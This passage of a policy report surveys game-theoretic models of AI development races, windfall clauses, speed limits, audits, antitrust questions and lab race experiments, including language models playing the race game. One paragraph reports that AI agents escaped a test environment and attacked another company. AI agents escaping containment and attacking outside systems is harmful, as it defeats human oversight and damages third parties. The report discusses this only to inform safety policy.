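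The information result, which seems to count against the disclosure that regulators generally want, comes from a model in which teams choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk losing all future profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back together, and at high levels perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Hidden progress makes it harder to hold back, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

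The kind of information developers disclose may therefore matter. Telling rivals how close the race is could do harm, while showing them that everyone is keeping to an agreement should help. A regulator could collect test results in confidence and publish only whether each developer complied, but the developers would then have to trust the regulator.

### Donating part of the prize

In Armstrong's model, anything that makes losing less painful makes the winner safer. He and his colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. The windfall clause could have a similar effect, although *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed it mainly to spread the gains and to support people who lose their jobs to automation.

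Under O'Keefe and colleagues' provisional schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A company earning $5 trillion in a $268 trillion world economy would owe about $488 billion a year, just under 10 percent of its profits. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning that much by 2060, they estimate an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, roughly 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

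Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong's race. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to good causes. Firms may value those causes less than their own profits, and the donation enmity e_wc measures by how much. At e_wc = 0 a firm is as happy with the donation as with keeping the money, and at e_wc = 1 the donated money is worth nothing to it. The clause multiplies the enmity between firms by

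(1 − τ) / (1 − τ·e_wc).

In the earlier example, if the winner donates half the prize (τ = 0.5) to causes with e_wc = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Enmity therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.72. The winner values its prize at 0.9 instead of 1 but is much more likely to get it, so its payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. The loser values the half that the winner keeps at 0.25 and the donated half at 0.40, so its payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.65 × 0.72 = 0.468.

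| Share of the prize donated | Safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sharing and safety support each other in this model, and both firms gain. The leader prefers to donate about 65 percent, the smallest share that makes full safety its best choice. Bova and colleagues also find that firms are usually more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it less intense.

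The 10 percent row raises safety by only 0.04, and it is close to the share a company would give away under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule in their $5 trillion example. Even a company that earned the entire gross world product would give away about 47 percent under that schedule. A clause designed to be affordable therefore does little for safety in this example. If firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only a pledge to donate the whole windfall guarantees full safety in every case.

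### Who signs, who pays and who chooses the causes

The result depends on what firms think of the causes. Bova and colleagues note that donation enmity may depend on how the causes are selected. It will presumably be low if the companies choose, but some companies may value the donation much less if recipient governments do. If e_wc rises to 0.6, donating half the prize raises safety to only 0.56 and leaves the leader with 0.39. This is slightly less than it would get without a clause, so it would refuse. It would, however, accept donating 79 percent, because that achieves full safety and leaves it with 0.53. Giving recipients more say, which supporters of self-determination want, could make companies less willing to sign.

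Bova and colleagues use an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Companies then have no incentive to leave the promise to others, but any one of them can block the clause by refusing to sign. A start-up that enters late raises the same problem.

Partial membership might still help. If only the leader in the example promises half its prize, the safety level is about 0.57 with the same payoffs, because the promise makes losing less bad for the rival, whether or not the rival has signed. The leader's own payoff rises to 0.51. However, the model fixes each firm's capability in advance, while a real signatory might struggle to attract investors who expect lower returns. If that reduced its lead from 0.2 to 0.15, its payoff from signing alone would be 0.39, and it would do better not to sign. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues treat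 staying competitive with companies that haven't signed as a design requirement for the clause.

The hardest condition to meet is that the winner actually pays. Once it has won without a disaster, it gains nothing more from the clause. In the example, it would have 1 if it kept everything and 0.9 if it paid. If rivals expect it to keep everything, the promise doesn't reassure them and safety falls back to 0.40. If they think it is equally likely to pay or not, safety is about 0.51.

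Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to leave the clause after learning who is ahead. This result applies to a leader that has not yet won the race, and they acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A public body that already owned shares in the developers, an option mentioned earlier for funding benefit sharing, would depend less on the winner's goodwill, although a company powerful enough to defy a court could probably ignore its shareholders as well.

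### When the rivals want power

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize and give away any part of it. They suggest that the prize might also be market share or economic power, but these are harder to donate than money. A state that wants military superiority, or protection from another state's, can't donate part of that prize to charity.

Suppose two states have an enmity of 1, so each thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.20. If nine tenths of the prize is power and one tenth is money, giving away all the money (again with e_wc = 0.2) raises safety to only 0.22. Some officials may prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which means an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit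 risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that a race would increase secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that distributing the windfall internationally would reduce hostile competition between countries. This is plausible where the countries are competing for income, but less so if the winner uses the money to gain allies, because the rival may then see the sharing as part of its defeat. Donations to poorer countries would still do good, but they might not make the race safer.

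To reduce enmity over power, states would have to share control of the technology, for instance through a joint laboratory like the one described earlier. Each would need to be confident that the other wasn't running a secret project, which is much harder to arrange than a transfer of money. Bova and colleagues leave clauses that cross borders and include competitors other than firms to future research, so their result is evidence about companies competing for profit and only weak evidence about the United States and China.

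### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Pairs of developers race through many rounds of work towards a large prize, earning a smaller income along the way. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Those who skip them are v times as fast but, with probability p, lose everything they have earned.

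In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Suppose two safe developers share the prize and earn an average of 1 each per round. Reckless developers finish v times as fast but lose their winnings with probability p. If v is 1.5, two reckless developers average 1.5(1 − p) each, so developers as a group do better with precautions when p is above 1 − 1/v, or 0.33. But a reckless developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize, averaging 3(1 − p), and leaves the safe one with almost nothing. Recklessness therefore spreads by imitation unless p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78.

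| Chance of disaster without precautions | What spreads by imitation | What is best for the group | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Skipping them | Skipping them | Slows useful work |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Skipping them | Taking them | Makes developers better off |
| Above 0.78 | Taking them | Taking them | Changes little |

At p = 0.6, for example, developers earn 1 each if everyone takes precautions and 0.6 each if nobody does. A developer who skips precautions while a rival takes them earns 1.2, so the safe outcome doesn't last without regulation. At p = 0.2, developers earn 1.2 each if everyone skips precautions, and enforcing precautions would reduce the group's earnings by a sixth.

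The middle band widens as more developers join. In a short race with many teams, the zone where developers choose safety without intervention disappears. The problem can reverse in long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize. Developers may then be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would sometimes raise developers' earnings.

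These thresholds are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Social welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, and the worst outcome for a developer is losing its payoff. Han and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold when competitors share the setback, but this still leaves out everyone else. Speed may justify a 20 percent chance of a failed product, but not the same chance of mass deaths, even if the developers would earn more on average. The lowest band therefore supports light rules for ordinary products, but not for systems that could kill people outside the race.

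*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards. Safe developers can slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting its misconduct, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge and staff. Either choice also slows the developer that makes it. In the middle risk band, penalties generally reduce recklessness more than rewards do, and strong penalties help even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. In the lowest risk band, very effective penalties hold back work that would have benefited the group, while rewards do not.

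Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may work better when someone can establish early that it is high. This offers some support for conditional access, which combines the two. But the advice about unknown risks is again based only on the developers' losses. If a catastrophe is possible, penalising a harmless project may be a much smaller mistake than failing to stop a dangerous one.

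These games may also not fit the industry well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that existing models focus on arms races in which the winner takes everything. Several developers now sell frontier models at the same time, so the runner-up still earns money. If the slower developer in Han's short race got a quarter of the prize, the band in which regulation helps would shrink from 0.33–0.78 to 0.33–0.60. Sharing the market thus has some of the same effect as a windfall clause. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a similar race took more risks when they fell behind, and a share of the prize may not completely remove the pressure to do so.

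The basic model also lets every developer compete with every other on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development is much less common in these networks than in the basic model, and there is less need for regulation. Grids in which every developer has the same number of neighbours differ very little from the basic model. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by targeting a few well-connected developers. That fits an industry with a handful of dominant companies, but the simulations use at least 100 developers who copy successful neighbours. The few companies at the frontier may watch one another too closely, and change strategy too rarely, for such imitation to describe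 them well.

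## Economic models of speed limits, audits and weak rules

Several recent economic models assume that companies work out their own best strategies instead of copying successful rivals. These models cover limits on the speed of development, safety audits, and duties on firms that adapt AI models for particular customers.

### A race for a prize under a shared danger

Gan models three frontier developers as they progress from the first AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each developer devotes 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so the second half of the progress takes only the last three months of the 18-month period.

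The danger is that a developer loses control of a system. It comes partly from having a capable model in use and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h and k rise with capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent level adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. If developers slow capability research, they know more about safety when they reach each dangerous level of capability, but they also spend more months at that level. They would have no reason to slow down if safety research taught them nothing.

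The developers also compete for a commercial prize worth three times as much as the rest of a developer's business. Arriving early improves the chance of winning it, so a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out all three.

A developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, and it also loses time and ground to its rivals. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut cumulative hazard by at least

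N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage from a month's lead, and π the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With Gan's numbers this is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule nobody gains or loses ground, so the threshold is just r, or 0.25 percent.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
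|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One slows to 0.06%, two race | 35% (the two racers) | 20 months (the two racers) | 57% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

One developer's restraint achieves 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds everyone. This is an unusually pure rivalry conflict, because the developers want the common limit, which by Gan's formulas more than triples the industry's expected value, even after discounting for the wait. But none would keep to it voluntarily, since each could gain by speeding up again.

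Governments might accept one year of delay more readily than four. A one-year limit achieves about 40 percent of the risk reduction, because most of the benefit comes from the years of safety research that follow.

The last two rows matter for benefit sharing because sharing chips and expertise could create a fourth frontier developer, whereas sharing access to finished systems doesn't add one.

### Which inputs are assumptions

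These percentages are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the judgment used to set how quickly safety research pays off all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the discount rate.

Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, then chooses the value of κ that makes that share the developers' best choice. So the model can't show that competition drives companies to spend half their computing power on capability research, but it does show that impatience and indifference to others' losses alone wouldn't make them race that fast at that level of danger. No value of κ produces the assumed share if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent.

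If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. The gap in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. The period under the common rule is about 48 months, and the industry's expected value rises by about a fifth instead of tripling. The common rule is still better than racing, but companies would have much less reason to lobby for it.

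Gan's model omits some of the largest effects. Developers earn nothing from customers along the way, which is why four racing developers end up with no computing power left to serve anyone. The model also leaves out the public. Patients waiting for a cure would bear most of the harm from 51 extra months of delay, but the model counts that wait only at the companies' discount rate of 3 percent a year. It excludes deaths in a catastrophe too, and including them would favour more caution. The model is therefore useful for studying the rivalry conflict, but it leaves out the direct conflict between safety and the early arrival of benefits.

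### Audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't cover the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before.

Audits could still lower the danger if they led developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety share would give a 4.1 percent chance. The gap arises partly because racing developers speed up. Once they know more about safety, a month's delay removes less hazard, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

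That response undoes only about a quarter of the improvement, though, since Gan's formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent if capability research stayed at 50 percent. The bigger problem is that the developers were already going too fast for safety research to keep up. The model may also exaggerate the speed-up, because at 75 and 25 percent the developers again have nothing left for customers.

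The conclusion about the accord therefore covers only its effect on speed. The model has no auditor who can find a dangerous system and get the developer to stop, and Gan makes no claim about how well the monitoring would work.

### Would openness slow the race?

In the same model, complete openness slows developers to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing a limit. If all three developers publish every capability finding immediately, they work from the same frontier and arrive together, so extra research no longer improves anyone's odds of winning the prize. Extra research also brings the shared danger forward in the same proportion as the reward. Each developer therefore weighs danger against reward as a single owner of the whole industry would, and together they choose the common rule's 0.06 percent.

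This would suit anyone who wants both safety and benefit sharing, since publication also gives poorer countries the knowledge. But it holds only if nobody outside the group uses what the developers publish.

Loss of control is the only catastrophe in the model. Outsiders never use published findings to build a weapon or train a dangerous system of their own. Suppose they could, and that this risk is independent of how slowly the three developers go. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, openness loses its entire advantage over a closed race when it gives outsiders a 22 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent, the break-even chance is 73 percent. Any added risk of misuse makes openness more dangerous than a closed common rule.

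The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A foreign developer could read everything the three developers publish, add its own private research, and take the prize. The three would then have a reason to speed up or stop publishing. Gan notes that publishing only to domestic developers would require limiting foreign access, but that would also remove most of the benefit to other countries.

Even without outsiders, the result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and keeping some research private brings back the contest. An open-weight release meets neither condition, because it usually comes after the developer has finished the model and needn't explain how to build the next one. The economic model also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If three companies with identical technology competed away most of their profits,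 they would probably refuse to publish.

### When two firms can hold back together

A pledge to slow down collapses in Gan's model partly because developers choose a research share once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, rivals respond to each other, so they can sometimes hold back without a regulator.

Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α as it races and shrink at rate β as its rival races. In the simplest version the hazard has the same value λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, and the outcome depends on two limits:

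- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race.
- If λ lies between that limit and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both hold back.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, holding back is still an equilibrium but constant racing isn't.

For example, let α = 1, β = 0.9 and g = 0.5, with time in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year, and if both keep pace with safety research, at 5 percent. They race when the hazard is below 5 percent a year, because the extra growth outweighs the danger for them. This threshold is alarming for everybody else, and it arises because the firms count only their own profits. Between 5 and 50 percent, both firms prefer to hold back, but each does so only if it expects the other to. Above 50 percent, a leader that has just reached the limit of safety research would pause for a while even against a rival that never pauses.

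Voluntary agreements might work in the middle range. Each firm can promise to hold back for as long as the other does and to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. Neither firm then wants to break it first, as long as it would soon be caught.

How much hidden progress matters depends on how long it stays hidden. Suppose firms use new models internally for L years before releasing them. A cheating firm then gains a lasting lead of L(1 − g). With a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the example gives these limits:

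| Hazard when ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which both firms hold back |
|---|---|
| 6% a year | 2.6 months |
| 10% a year | 11.5 months |
| 20% a year | 2.6 years |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are independent specialists, such as staff of the evaluation group METR, who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. If rivals learn about cheating immediately, the lag disappears, so audits can affect speed, which they can't do in Gan's model. But the White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and an audit wouldn't reassure rivals who never hear about it.

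The lag version also assumes that a hidden model is harmless until the firm releases it. That looks wrong after July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of them were running an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. An embedded evaluator might therefore do more good by spotting danger inside the company than by reassuring its rivals.

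There is a cost to the leader as well. In the equilibrium where firms hold back, a firm that is slightly ahead waits while its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that wants to keep its lead would probably not accept a tie. (If safety research is far behind, the leader in the model doesn't accept one either, and races on.)

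### Duties along the supply chain

Many safety rules apply to companies that don't train frontier models. For example, a hospital supplier may buy a general-purpose model, adapt it and sell the result. Regulators then have to decide how to divide the required safety work between the original developer and the supplier.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI development as a game with two moves. A developer first invests in performance and safety, then a specialist firm adds to both, and the two split the revenue in fixed shares. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the finished product, or for both.

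Their basic example shows how a weak rule can make a product less safe. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires a minimum of only 0.4. If the developer stops investing in safety, the specialist must bring the product to 0.4 alone, instead of the 0.25 it would otherwise choose. This raises the developer's payoff from safety slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20, so the developer stops investing and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

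| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Finished product | Developer's payoff from safety | Specialist's payoff from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the product alone has the same effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule will backfire whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A minimum for the developer alone never backfires. The last row shows that suitable rules for both firms can double safety and raise both payoffs, since neither firm can leave the safety work to the other.

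*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a required minimum does not backfire. One developer again supplies the model, but several specialist firms compete for customers, and accidents raise their costs. A minimum below the level these firms already choose changes nothing, and a higher one raises total safety investment.

The models disagree mainly because the specialist responds differently in each when the developer does less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist's cost depends only on how much safety it adds. It adds 0.25 whatever level the developer leaves it, so without a rule, any cut by the developer makes the finished product less safe. This gives the developer a reason to invest, which the weak rule removes. Tsoy treats safety training as buying data, with each extra batch costing the same but improving safety less than the last. The specialist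 therefore buys enough to reach a target level. Because it already makes up for the developer's cuts without a rule, the developer has no such reason to invest for a weak rule to remove.

The papers also differ in how the developer is paid. With fixed revenue shares, the developer collects half the revenue from safety work that the specialist pays for. In Tsoy's paper, firms negotiate the developer's fee after the developer has invested, and they pay less for an AI model that needs more work. Laufer and colleagues also let firms bargain over revenue shares, but before anyone invests, and weak rules still backfired. The target-level response by itself rules out backfiring from a weak rule.

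A weak rule is probably harmless if specialist firms test a finished product until it meets a fixed standard, but it may backfire if they run the same checks on whatever they buy. A regulator could try to find out which assumption fits a particular industry. Nobody seems to have measured this, so a rule that also covers the developer is the safer choice. The broader rule also suits small firms, since the weak rule in the example cuts the specialist's payoff by almost four fifths.

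Countries without frontier developers may not have that choice. They can easily regulate a local firm that adapts a foreign model, but they have less power over the foreign company that trained it. If the backfiring model is right, a weak national rule could lower safety and shift costs from a rich foreign company to local ones. These countries might do better to act together and require safety evidence from the foreign developer as a condition of selling in any of their markets.

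Neither model is very informative about catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and considers errors such as toxic output or bad legal advice, for which customers and courts punish the seller. Competition between specialist firms can then encourage safety, because careful firms gain an advantage over careless ones. They would gain no such advantage in a catastrophe that destroyed every company.

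### The antitrust problem

The racing models support a limit that binds every competitor, but competitors usually can't agree on one among themselves. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint commitment to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

In September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies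 illegally agreed to slow down and that this lowers the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The claim depends partly on whether several chief executives made an agreement by endorsing the same essay on the same day.

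The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which achieves only 27 percent of the possible gain in Gan's calibration. If the subscribers are right about the law, companies are allowed to slow down individually but not to agree among themselves to slow down, which would work better.

There are good reasons for antitrust scrutiny of such agreements, though, because companies that agree to innovate less also save money and protect their position. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". But the usual antitrust remedy, more competitors, makes the race in Gan's model more dangerous.

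Under the common rule in the model, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 45 to about 95 percent. Subscribers would get much more of the existing service but wait longer for a better one. Because the model contains no prices, it isn't clear whether the slower pace would leave them better or worse off.

Current and former officials mostly say that existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered to meet developers with specific concerns. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats. Similar reasoning would probably allow two developers to warn each other about an attack that defeats their safeguards. But Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing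 of releases.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight describe its protection as only partial. In November 2026 it was still an open question whether coordinated slowing was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put that question to contributors.

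A limit set by Congress or a regulator would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other. Incumbents could still lobby for a rule that suits them, but legislators and smaller rivals would see them doing it.

Private agreements are also hard to monitor. In the two-firm model, each firm holds back because it can see its rival's unreleased progress. But antitrust lawyers advise competitors to share as little commercially sensitive information as possible, and the quality of an unreleased model is among the most sensitive. An embedded evaluator could avoid disclosing it by reporting only whether each firm complies. The evaluator would still be enforcing an agreement on pace, however, so the companies would need either a law backing the agreement or an antitrust waiver.

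## Laboratory race games and opinion surveys

Formal models of a race require assumptions about how competitors behave. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by paying people to compete in laboratory race games. They can also ask people which rules they want, though the answers depend a lot on how they ask.

### How people played an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online as rival companies. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points. If both players choose Safe, they get 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From round five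 onwards, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know which round will be the last. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

Only the winner, or both players after a tie, can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback equals a maximum set by the experimenters multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20 percent chance of a setback.

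The payoffs in a nine-round race show what the players were up against:

| Expected points for the player described | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, rival does the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, rival does the same | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe just once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
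| **Unsafe choices in the experiment** | **64.0%** | **55.8%** | **56.4%** |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, players do better without precautions. At 60 or 90 percent, both players do much better if both stay Safe, but either can beat a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe in a single round. This is a rivalry conflict, and most choices in these higher-risk games were Unsafe.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Domingos and Han had preregistered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. An evolutionary model of the same game also did badly. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), it predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at the 60 percent level and 2 percent at the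 90 percent level. One possible reason people barely responded to the extra danger is that edging ahead of a cautious rival pays almost equally well in both conditions.

The higher figure at 10 percent is harder to interpret because Domingos and Han added that condition after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. In regressions that account for nationality and other personal traits, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

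The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with more than double the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Domingos and Han looked for all of these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal. If players do copy their rivals' unsafe moves, regulators should worry most about the first developer to cut corners, because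 others will follow.

### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

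The models also varied much less than people did. A clustering algorithm sorted the records of play into 11 common patterns, and human players showed all of them. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. That move accounts for 7 percent of the weight in a statistical model that predicts GPT-5.4-nano's choices, compared with 48 percent in the statistical model for humans.

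Pham and colleagues report results for two small OpenAI models in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time at each group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the results don't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

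It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. An audit tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a round and 17 percent of those that required working out an expected payoff. The larger models may do better.

These results make simulated companies a poor way to test a policy. Swapping one model for another can change the share of Unsafe choices by 66 percentage points, whereas raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 percent changed that share by about 8 points among human players. A ministry that ran such a simulation would mostly be measuring the effect of its choice of model. Giving the simulated executives personalities doesn't help much. Telling a model that its executive likes risk, instead of avoiding it, raised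 Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, but people's own appetite for risk made no measurable difference to how they played.

If one reckless competitor can pull the others along, a simulation with only cautious players will make a safety rule look unnecessary. Mixing several models would restore some of the missing variety, but most models don't react to rivals as people do. Models may still be useful for cheap trial runs, such as finding confusing instructions before paying human players.

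### What the game leaves out

Players in the human experiment automatically see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Real developers and governments would have to negotiate inspections to learn as much. But the players can't talk, sign an agreement or punish cheating, so the game can't show whether verification would help them keep an agreement. They can't promise to share the prize either, so the game doesn't test the windfall clause.

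The setback also affects only the player who took the risk. A reckless player can take the prize from a rival but can't harm anyone outside the race. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, so the 56 percent figure doesn't estimate how many would risk public safety. The stakes were small too, with a bonus of at most £5. Larger stakes could make people more cautious about a setback or more eager for the prize, and the experiment can't show which.

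The laboratory games resemble competition between states even less, since a government may see a rival's victory as a threat to national survival. Players who lost the race missed out on only a pound or two, although the instructions told them that they were competing for "technological supremacy".

### How the wording of a survey moves the answer

Few people object to a safeguard that has no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely US voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Voters were asked whether they agreed with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks. Using the same format, the institute found that 82 percent want companies to delay building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled.

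Other pollsters mention a possible drawback of regulation in their questions. English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026), writing for the polling company YouGov, drew on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries. One question asked which mattered more: effective government rules, "even if this slows down the development of AI", or the freedom to develop new technology with less regulation. A majority chose regulation in every country where they asked, including those where most opinion of AI is favourable. But slower development isn't much of a sacrifice for people who have little use for AI.

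Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a survey that required 2,774 adults in Britain to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. Respondents preferred safety on all six, by between three to one and seven to one. The policies included child safety, copyright and access to health service data, so "safety" covers much more than catastrophic risk.

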